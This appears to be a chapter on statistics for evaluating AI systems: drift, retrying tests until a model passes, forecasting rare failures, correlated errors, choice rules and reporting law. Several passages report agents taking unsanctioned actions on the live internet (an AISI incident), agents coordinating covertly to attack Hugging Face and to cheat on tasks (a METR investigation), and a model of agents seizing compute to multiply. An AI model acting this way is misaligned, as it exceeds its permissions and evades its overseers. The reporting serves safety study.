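The assistant can also change over time for reasons other than its memory. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests looking for drift by repeating a task with the same model version, configuration, tools and initial memory. The shop could give its fixed set of old requests to both the copy it saved after 100 sessions and the current one. If only the current copy got worse, its newer notes would be the likely cause.

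The people grading a long test can also change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. A second, stricter reviewer joined in May and scored about half of each later batch. This reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches, which would have lowered the overall average by about 0.4 even if the agent had stayed the same. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. They could adjust because the first reviewer had scored recordings from every batch.

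The agent's performance also shifted between recorded software releases. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, these shifts create as much uncertainty as the largest change they saw from a release. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on a few sudden changes, but it suggests that a deployed agent may need to be re-evaluated within weeks rather than years.

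### Retrying until the system passes

Because resetting a system is easy, a tester can repeat a failed test until the system passes. Suppose a safety check wrongly passes a bad system 5% of the time. In 20 independent attempts, that system has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The calculation is the same as for false alarms in 20 subgroups.

A company that reported only the successful attempt would probably get its bad system approved. If it reported all 20 results, readers would typically see one pass and 19 failures. Retries are legitimate when users also get 20 attempts and can recognise a success, as pass@k describes. But a safety check is meant to show how the system will behave when nobody can retry.

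Selective reporting can also make a system look worse than it is. If an assistant fails in 1% of runs, a critic who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A transcript of one failure shows that the assistant can fail, but readers need to know the number of attempts to judge how often it does.

The simplest remedy is to set the number of runs before testing and report every result. The tester should also choose the saved state in advance, since trying 20 saved states and reporting only the best one is another way of retrying. Some runs fail for technical reasons, so the tester should state beforehand which ones may be excluded and later report how many were. Alisch and colleagues report excluding 22 of 15,972 test sessions because they failed.

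Fixing the number of runs is harder when developers change the system after each failure and submit it again, because nobody knows how many versions there will be. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, address this for AI systems that carry out statistical tests. Their method divides a total error allowance among all future attempts. In simplified form, the chance of wrongly approving version r must be no more than

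6δ/(π²r²),

where δ is the total allowance. With δ at 5%, the first version gets an allowance of about 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. However many versions the developers submit, these allowances never add up to more than 5%. Later versions therefore have to pass a stricter check, which takes more test data.

Each version also gets newly simulated data, because developers remember which cases the system failed even after a reset. They can adjust the next version until it passes those cases without improving on others. In an extreme case, a version could answer only the stored cases correctly.

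Sun and colleagues tried the method on two AI analysts, one that judges whether two drugs are equivalent and one that decides whether to launch a product feature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten successive changes to each analyst. The researchers wanted a false positive rate of no more than 5%. When they accepted every change without a check, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With their method, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the analysts had 82% and 96% as much power to detect real effects as they would have had with an ideal choice of valid changes.

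The guarantee covers only the kinds of cases that the researchers simulated. The shop would have trouble using it for refund requests, because it can't generate an endless supply of realistic customers. It could set aside a large pool of real requests and use each in only one check, but the pool would eventually run out.

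## How should failures be counted across many running copies?

Suppose the shop's vendor tests the assistant on 10,000 randomly chosen requests, each in a fresh copy, and sees no serious failures, such as a refund sent to a stranger. By the same 95% upper limit that applied to repeated runs of one item, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million customer requests would produce 300 serious failures.

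By the rule of three, after n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 300 failures are therefore an upper limit, and the real number could be far lower. But to show that the rate is below one in a million, the vendor would need about three million runs without a failure. A smaller test will probably miss a failure that rare, and a replay of recorded conversations can miss it too.

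The limit is also much weaker if the vendor runs 100 requests 100 times each. For failures that depend on the request, the effective sample size is only 100, because of the design effect of repeated runs. The assistant could always fail on up to 3% of all requests, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million uses.

### Forecasting failures that a test has not seen

A run that ends well can come close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the test. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They then measure how fast the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

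Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests a pattern for this rise. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, then for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is two thirds.

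| Number of prompts (n) | −log₁₀ Q | Elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one run each would almost certainly have shown no failures here. According to the forecast, a deployment with 100,000 prompts will probably include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

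Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, and calculated how likely four models, two versions each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, were to give one particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000.

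The average forecast error was 1.7 powers of ten, so if 72% of forecasts were within one power, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and true value was less than 2 percentage points. The method tended to overestimate the risk. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, including the many harmless ones.

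In a more realistic test, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of the harmful information. They could no longer calculate the probability of such an answer directly, so they had to estimate it from 100 or 500 answers to each prompt. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time. An outside tester who sees only a model's answers would also have to estimate probabilities from samples, and 100 answers per prompt are too few to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million.

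The method can also forecast the chance that a behaviour occurs at least once in the whole deployment. If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i, and each prompt is run once, this chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure across a deployment can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 prompts each have an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

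All of these forecasts assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may start using it for new purposes. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a kind of request that makes up one in a million, and if those requests cause failures for a different reason, the trend among the tested prompts won't reveal it. The experiments also stopped at deployments a thousand times larger than the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. The models tested are now old, so the accuracy figures are better evidence that the approach can work than of how large its errors would be on current models. A developer could check this by forecasting from 1,000 recorded requests to a current model and comparing the forecast with the failures in a million others.

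### Ten failures or a thousand at once

The rule of three assumes that runs fail independently. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an assistant, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing on any given morning. The company should average ten failures a morning whether the copies fail separately or all together.

| | Copies fail independently | All copies fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
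| Typical morning | 4 to 17 failures | No failures |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance that a test of 100 copies on one morning finds a failure | 63% | 1% |

As with the assistant that failed on every request on its bad days, staff could take over from ten failed copies but not from 1,000.

Testing more copies at once doesn't solve the problem, as the last row of the table shows. If all copies share a fault that appears on some mornings, 10,000 runs on one morning count as only one observation of it. To show that such a fault occurs on fewer than 1% of mornings, the company would need about 300 mornings without a failure.

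Most real cases fall between these extremes. The standard deviation of the number of failures among N copies is

√(N p(1 − p)(1 + ρ(N − 1))),

where p is the failure rate and 1 + ρ(N − 1) is the design effect, with ρ as the correlation between two copies. With 1,000 copies and a 1% failure rate, it is 3.1 if ρ is zero and 10.4 if ρ is only 0.01. A correlation too small to notice in a pair of copies can therefore make bad mornings much worse.

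Correlated mistakes also make backup copies less useful. If three copies make mistakes independently and the company uses the majority answer, a 1% error rate falls to about 0.03%. If the copies always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 1%. Using models from different companies should help, but only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem under the name "monoculture", a farming term for growing one crop everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the usual worry that when many employers or lenders adopt the same accurate algorithm, average decisions improve in normal conditions, but results can be much worse after an unexpected shock. They show that a shared algorithm can cause harm even without a shock. But a fault shared by 1,000 copies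 may be easier to fix than 1,000 unrelated faults, because one repair may correct every copy.

### The same person failing again and again

Failures can also be concentrated on a few people. Suppose 10,000 customers make ten requests each, and the assistant fails on 1,000 of the 100,000 requests. If the failures fall at random, about 956 customers experience at least one, and only about 43 experience more than one. But the same total could come from 100 customers whose every request fails, perhaps because the assistant can't handle the way they write. The success rate is 99% in both cases, so telling them apart requires counting failures per customer.

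A customer failed by one shop's system can try another shop, but this doesn't help if that shop's system fails them too. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, one person in 1,000 will be failed by all three. If the systems all fail the same people, that rises to one person in ten.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad results from every decision-maker. They hypothesized that systems built from shared components would produce more of it, and tested this on datasets used in fairness research. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so comparing group averages could miss much of the problem. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large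 general model that developers adapt to particular tasks), because the effect depended heavily on how developers adapted it.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern, with systems all failing on the same cases, in several settings where companies already used such systems. Improving individual models mostly did not reduce it. One possible explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone. To test this, the researchers compared medical images that two dermatologists had both judged correctly, both judged wrongly, or disagreed about. The dermatologists' errors partly predicted which images all the systems would fail on, so difficulty explains some of the overlap. Shared data and methods may explain some of the rest.

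*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

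Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair from Google and Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Some of this agreement would arise even between unrelated models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is too low a baseline. But a company that uses a second model as a backup needs to know how often both will be wrong, whatever the reason.

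Shared errors can also cause failures to be undercounted when one model grades another. Suppose a system gives 200 wrong answers, and a second model grades them against its own answers. If the grader is also wrong on 100 of those questions, and gives the same wrong answer as the system on 60% of that 100, it will mark 60 failures as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders this way overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

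### Does using different models protect people?

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 language models to score real CVs against real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas the figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random.

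The 20% figure measures agreement and includes people whom every firm was right to reject. If all 20 firms ranked applicants perfectly for the same job, they would interview the same 25% and reject the other 75%. To count failures, a tester would need to know how many suitable applicants every firm had rejected.

In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so half the applicants went without a job however the firms ranked them. When all the firms used the same model, the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose, so on average the people hired ended up at firms they liked better. That average leaves out everyone who wasn't hired, and the same people would tend to miss out again if the market ran again with the same model. Using the same model everywhere also made applying widely less useful. Applicants to 30 firms were about twice as likely to be hired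 as applicants to one firm, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the newest models, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. Accuracy mattered more than variety in this case, so requiring firms to use different models could leave them with worse ones.

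*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting people out of a whole field. It also argues that some concerns about people's control over their own prospects favour a single algorithm, while others favour several. The findings on correlated errors are a reason to be cautious about using several algorithms as a remedy, since a person may fare no better with 20 algorithms that make the same mistakes than with one.

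Finding these people requires results from several systems on the same cases. Public leaderboards already have such data, but employers usually don't. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that few studies have looked at correlations across firms.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Two incidents in July 2026 show how much a failure count depends on the unit being counted. The first happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI staff ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm.

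| Unit | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |
| Runs with at least one | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| Runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with at least one | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with at least one | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Runs of the other five models with at least one | 0 of 44 |

Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 16%, but that isn't the share of runs that went wrong or the chance that a run will go wrong. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, so they are closer to one long failure than to 19 separate ones. The 8% depends on the mix of models, and would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer, because their average rate could still be as high as 7% by the same calculation as for the 10,000 runs.

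Even separate runs were not independent here, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. The usual formula would give a 95% interval of about 5% to 14% for the share of runs with an unsanctioned action, but it assumes that no run affects another. All the runs also used the same challenge, under conditions that customers don't have. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI therefore says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

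### Seven hundred agents and one attack

The second incident involved far more copies. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each meant to work alone. Some found a way to communicate, and a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single research model.

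| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
| --- | --- |
| All agents launched | About 700 of tens of thousands (a few per cent at most) |
| Agents that used the shared message board | About 700 of 1,200 (58%) |
| Agents active on the board during the attack that had been there for at least four hours beforehand | Over 90% of 533 |

Joining could look rare among these agents from the first figure and almost universal from the last, because most of them never came into contact with the group. The 58% doesn't imply that the other 42% refused, since many of them were probably not running during the attack. The vast majority of agents using the board at its height did take part.

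The decisions to join were not independent either. Among agents on the board, the share taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. Treating 1,200 agents as independent would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points around the 58%, but the share might have been far lower if that one agent had failed. The launch provides only one observation for estimating how often launches of this size lead to an attack.

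The agents also behaved differently from one another. Some organised the work, others carried out tasks, and some risked failing their own assignments to get information for the rest. Their assignments affected their behaviour too, since the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually ones that had been given an impossible task by mistake.

The evidence that this can happen more than once is stronger for the agents' communication than for the attack. On 8 July, agents set up two message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second, larger one did not know about the first. Agents had also used a board in June, which OpenAI erased on 6 July. Copies of similar models under similar conditions repeatedly had the same idea, without needing to learn it from each other.

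The investigators received transcripts chosen mainly because the agents had used the board, so these numbers can't show how the thousands of other agents behaved. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and those agents made errors. Many of the agents under study stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because of some outside process, so the final count of participants depends partly on when they were cut off.

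### When a group can do what its members cannot

If copies help each other, even a perfect test of single copies may be a poor guide to how a large group behaves. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) illustrate this with a simple model of agents that obtain computing power without permission and use it to start more agents. They count an agent as one unit only if it is active and can help add others. A controller and its subagents count as one unit when they act as one system.

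In each period, a population of N units loses a fraction μ of its members. If a joint attempt to expand succeeds, it adds κ new units per existing one. With p(N) as the chance of success, the expected change in one period is about

N × (κ × p(N) − μ).

The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. When agents work separately, their chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are, so small and large populations either both grow or both shrink. When they collaborate, p(N) can rise with N. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the threshold is 20%. A population of ten agents with a 5% chance of success would then shrink by an average of 7.5% per period, while a population of 1,000 with a 30% chance would grow by an average of 5%, even though no individual agent is more capable.

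The model is theoretical and untested against data, and Crawley and Tanaka don't present it as a forecast. It assumes that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one and that computing power doesn't run short. If either assumption is wrong, growth could slow or stop. Still, the model shows why 10,000 clean runs by isolated copies can't establish a limit on what 10,000 communicating copies might do. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing progressively larger populations in controlled environments and measuring how abilities change with size. Each population would count as one result, as a controller and its subagents do, so a tester would need several populations of each size.

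## What should be reported, and how should it guide a decision?

Suppose the shop's owner must use test results to choose between two assistants. Staff have graded each one on a separate random sample of 1,000 requests.

| | English (900 requests) | Spanish (100 requests) | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant A | 855 (95%) | 65 (65%) | 92% |
| Assistant B | 815 (91%) | 85 (85%) | 90% |

### Four rules for choosing

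| Rule | A | B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest mean on the real mix of requests | 92% | 90% | A |
| Best result in the worst subgroup | 65% | 85% | B |
| Highest mean among systems with at least 80% in every subgroup | Excluded | 90% | B |
| Highest mean over the worst-served 20% of requests | 80% | 88% | B |

The mean counts every customer's success equally, so gains to some customers can make up for losses to others. Choosing B over A would mean 40 more failures in English and 20 fewer in Spanish. B is the better choice if failing a Spanish-speaking customer is more than twice as bad as failing an English-speaking one. That could be true if the shop's staff speak only English and can't help when a conversation in Spanish goes wrong. The evidence that B is better in Spanish is also stronger than the evidence that A is better overall, even though the mean is usually the most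 precise of the four figures because it uses all the data. B's 20-point lead in Spanish has a margin of error of about 12 points, while A's two-point overall lead has a margin of about 2.5.

The worst-subgroup rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view that we should judge social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. The rule gives no weight to other subgroups, so an assistant that scored 86% in both languages would beat B even though it would fail about 40 more customers in every 1,000.

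This rule is also sensitive to luck, because a system that performs equally well in every group can still score low in one by chance. Suppose one assistant has a true success rate of 85% in every language and a rival has 80%. A tester gives the better assistant 50 requests in each of ten languages and the rival 500 requests in each of two. The better assistant's worst result will typically be about 77%, and the rival's about 79%. A fair comparison tests both systems on the same groups, with the same number of requests in each.

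Setting a minimum for every subgroup assumes that everyone is owed a certain standard, and that only the total matters once everyone has it. The owner's choice depends on the minimum. At 60% she would choose A, at 80% B, and at 90% neither, leaving the work to staff. Noise can also decide whether an assistant passes. An assistant with a true success rate of 85% in each of ten languages, tested on 100 requests in each, has about a 50% chance of scoring below 80% in at least one. The owner could instead require the whole 95% interval for each group to be above the minimum, but then B would also fail at 80%, because its Spanish interval extends from 77% to 91%. She would need about 250 Spanish requests with the same success rate to put the whole interval above 80%.

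The mean of the worst few per cent comes from finance, where analysts call it expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. The owner ranks requests by their subgroup's success rate and averages the rates over a chosen share of requests, starting from the lowest. With a share of 10% or less, only Spanish requests count, so the result equals the worst subgroup's rate. With a share of 20%, half the requests counted are in English, so A gets (65 + 95)/2 = 80%. B scores higher than A until the share reaches about 55%. The rule gives priority to the people served worst, but a tiny group can't decide the result alone. It is also useful for planning a new deployment, because 80% is the lowest mean A could get if the mix of languages changed but no language's share grew more than fivefold.

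The rule can't distinguish A from B if the owner ranks single requests instead of groups. A failed on 80 requests and B on 100, so the worst 5% (50 requests) are all failures for both, and both score zero. She would need repeated runs to estimate each request's success rate, then new runs to measure the requests that ranked lowest.

For the shop, the most defensible rule is probably to set a minimum score for each language before testing, then choose the system with the highest mean among those that meet it, because the owner can explain both numbers to a customer. The results by language also reveal an option that none of the rules considers and that nobody would see from the means of 92% and 90% alone. If software can recognise the language of a request, the shop can send English requests to A and Spanish ones to B. On these figures, that would give a mean of 94%, with 85% in the worst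 group.

### Letting users set the weights

The designer of a public leaderboard chooses one set of weights for everybody. On LMArena, the weights depend on what visitors type. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of LMArena prompts from April to July 2025 concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. A question about how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry" was asked 205 times in slightly different wordings.

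One tool lets people choose the kinds of prompt they care about, set a weight for each and see how the ranking of models changes. In a study with ten practitioners, the tool appeared to help them look past the overall ranking, but the study was too small to show whether they chose better models.

Narrower topics still give less precise results in the tool. The 135,634 votes cover 53 models, and each vote compares two of them. The tool's middle level has 53 categories, and one of average size gives each model about 97 comparisons and a margin of error of about 10 points on its win rate. The finest level has 400 categories, and one of average size gives each model about 13 comparisons and a margin of about 27 points. A user who puts all the weight on a narrow topic may be ranking models mostly by luck. Users can also easily adjust the weights until a favourite comes first, so a company should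 fix its weights before it looks at the ranking.

### Weights that change what developers build

A leaderboard also influences what developers work on. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party sets a reward and another decides how to earn it. The benchmark's designer publishes the weights, and a developer then spends effort where it will raise the score most for its cost. For a single kind of item, the best weight is

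v = xw/(x + rs).

Here w is the value to society of better performance on that kind of item, x is how readily effort improves that performance, s is the variance in results that effort doesn't explain, and r is the developer's aversion to risk. The variance matters because a risk-averse developer puts in less effort when good work may not show up in the score.

Suppose an improvement in Spanish is worth twice as much as one in English (w = 2 and w = 1), with x and r equal to 1 for both. The results are noisier in Spanish, with s = 1.2 for Spanish and 0.1 for English. The best weights are 2/2.2 = 0.91 for Spanish and 1/1.1 = 0.91 for English, so the leaderboard should weight the two languages equally even though Spanish matters more.

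With many kinds of item, one activity can improve several at once, and the formula becomes

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

M records how readily the kinds of item can be improved, separately and together, and Σ records how their noise varies together.

The formula gives a noisy group less weight, and small groups are usually noisy. This conflicts with the worst-subgroup rule, which gives all the weight to one group however noisy its result. The remedy is to measure the group better. If all the noise in Spanish came from having too few test items, ten times as many would cut s to 0.12 and raise the weight to about 1.8. But part of s comes from chance in training, which more test items would not reduce.

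Haupt and colleagues estimated the three ingredients separately for items in OLMES, a collection of common benchmarks. They based social value on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. Few items matched work that these workers wanted improved, and none of the highest-value items by this measure came from a mathematics benchmark. Training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the items, reinforcement learning on a third, and more pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text) on only 14%.

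Those results are a poor guide to how a leaderboard for today's best systems should weight its items. The cost estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters and the noise estimates from models with 410 million, both far smaller than leading systems. The estimate of pretraining's cost rests on only three versions of a model. Haupt and colleagues also say that workers' preferences leave out consumers, students and safety, among other things. The formula is meant for someone whose weights influence developers. The shop's owner is picking a finished product, and her choice will hardly affect what developers do, so she should weight requests by their value to her and her customers.

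### Releasing results item by item

Each of these rules needs more than a mean, and a published file of item results with subgroup labels would let readers apply whichever rule they prefer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing such files should be the norm. The researchers built an archive, OpenEval, to show that this is feasible. It now has more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, from 444 models. Each record holds the original item, the input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score.

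This is about 67 responses per item, from many different models, so the archive is much better for studying items than for measuring how reliably one model handles a single item.

The paper gives two examples of what item results can reveal. In a set of simple deduction puzzles, the researchers grouped items on which models performed similarly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" into another. As in Web of Lies, the models' scores seem to depend partly on which answers they tend to give. The other example is a check for faulty items, similar to the one by Hu and colleagues. For some MMLU items, models' scores had a near-zero or negative correlation with their scores on all the other items. Nobody could have noticed either problem from a leaderboard that published only totals.

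One objection to publishing test items is that they may end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. The paper argues that a public list of items helps honest developers filter them out and helps outsiders spot suspicious results. It also suggests keeping some items secret, giving access only to registered researchers, or publishing after a delay.

The first part of this reply is weak because filtering works only if developers choose to do it, and it can miss new training examples modelled on the test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from the Canadian government department that hosts the Canadian AI Safety Institute, warns of such examples and concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk. A small secret portion is also poor at detecting leaks. If a benchmark publishes 800 items and keeps back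 200 of similar difficulty, the difference between a model's two scores has a margin of error of about 6 points at a score of 80%, so a smaller boost from leaked items could go unnoticed.

Another argument for secrecy, besides preventing cheating, is that developers who don't know the test items have to improve their systems generally. AI Evaluation Digest describes a paper that uses game theory to make this case for private, randomised benchmarks. But evaluators can avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and reporting by publishing each item's label, number of runs and number of passes while keeping its text secret. Readers could then calculate subgroup results and margins of error, and apply all four rules. They could not check the quality of the questions, so a trusted outsider would still have to inspect the text.

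The other objection is the burden on evaluators. The paper argues that tests don't have to be rerun, because they already produce the responses, and that the remaining work is mostly converting, checking and uploading them. This is convincing for multiple-choice tests but less so for agents, whose transcripts can be very long and may contain passwords or customers' details that someone has to remove. The paper acknowledges that maintaining a shared archive will need lasting funding.

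Privacy is a harder problem, because the most useful records come from real use. Publishing a puzzle about sheep harms nobody, but the hospital's records would include the 12 patients over 70 who lived alone and had kidney disease. Removing their names might not protect them, since a neighbour could recognise one of them from those facts. Leaving out small groups protects the people in them but hides any failure that affects them. The paper notes that registering researchers doesn't remove legal limits on sharing data, and that nobody has yet shown that its proposed safeguards work in practice. Letting an independent auditor compute the results inside the hospital seems safer than any public release of its records.

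### What evaluators are advised to report, and what they report

At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. It advises evaluators to withhold anything that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. It doesn't ask for results by item or by subgroup, so a report on assistant A could follow all of this advice without giving results for Spanish.

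ISED also recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every score. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. ISED warns that a model that answers 87 correctly may not be better, because the intervals overlap. The warning is right for 100 questions, but overlap is a rough test. If the models had scored the same percentages on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the intervals would still overlap slightly, even though a four-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the results for each question are reported, readers can test the difference directly.

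Broader agreement is at an early stage. According to AI Evaluation Digest, the group Evals-Consensus published its first guidance in 2026 after a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the others' views between rounds. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. NAAIMES (2026), the international network that published the guidance on automated tests, has also produced a guide for third-party evaluators. But UK AISI lists several questions the network has not settled, including what evaluators should share, how flexible report templates should be and how to test whole systems instead of models alone. The last question matters most to the shop because its assistant includes more than a model.

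Current reports fall short of even the modest version of this advice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. When a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%. Some gaps may come from the study's source databases rather than the original reports. Still, writing down a temperature takes almost no effort, so effort can't be the main reason that evaluators publish so little.

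Few outsiders check the scores either. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Reuel and colleagues propose tracing every score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a subdivision such as algebra and the metric used. This would show readers which part of a test a number came from, but the levels do not go down to individual items.

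### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to report by subgroup. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, when appropriate, performance for the specific people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Annex IV requires the developer's technical documentation to give accuracy for these groups as well as overall accuracy. Article 10 requires test data to be suitably representative of them. The Act doesn't set a minimum score for any group or a minimum group size.

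These duties were postponed in 2026 and now begin in December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. There is no evidence on compliance yet. An ordinary customer-service assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the shop would probably not have to report its Spanish results.

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower and more exact. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have had an independent audit within the past year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

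impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

Here is an invented example with only two ethnic categories.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.50 |

Women's ratio would be 0.73 if applicants were grouped by sex alone, and Black applicants' ratio would be 0.71 if they were grouped by ethnicity alone. Only the combined categories show the ratio of 0.50 for Black women. The law sets no minimum ratio, but federal guidelines from 1978 used four fifths as a rule of thumb. By that standard, the ratio for every group except white men would raise concern.

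Like the worst-subgroup rule, the impact ratio is sensitive to chance, which can lower the worst group's selection rate and also raise the best group's rate, to which it is compared. The ratio of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.77. Suppose a tool selects 30% of every group and the auditor examines 14 combined categories with 50 applicants each. By chance alone, the highest rate will typically be about 41% and the lowest about 19%, which gives a ratio of about 0.46. The city's rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, but don't require a margin of error. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that selected people at random would do well on it.

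Compliance with the New York law appears to be poor. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires. The true rate of compliance is unknown, because the law gives employers much discretion over whether their tools are covered, and outsiders can't see which employers use one. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

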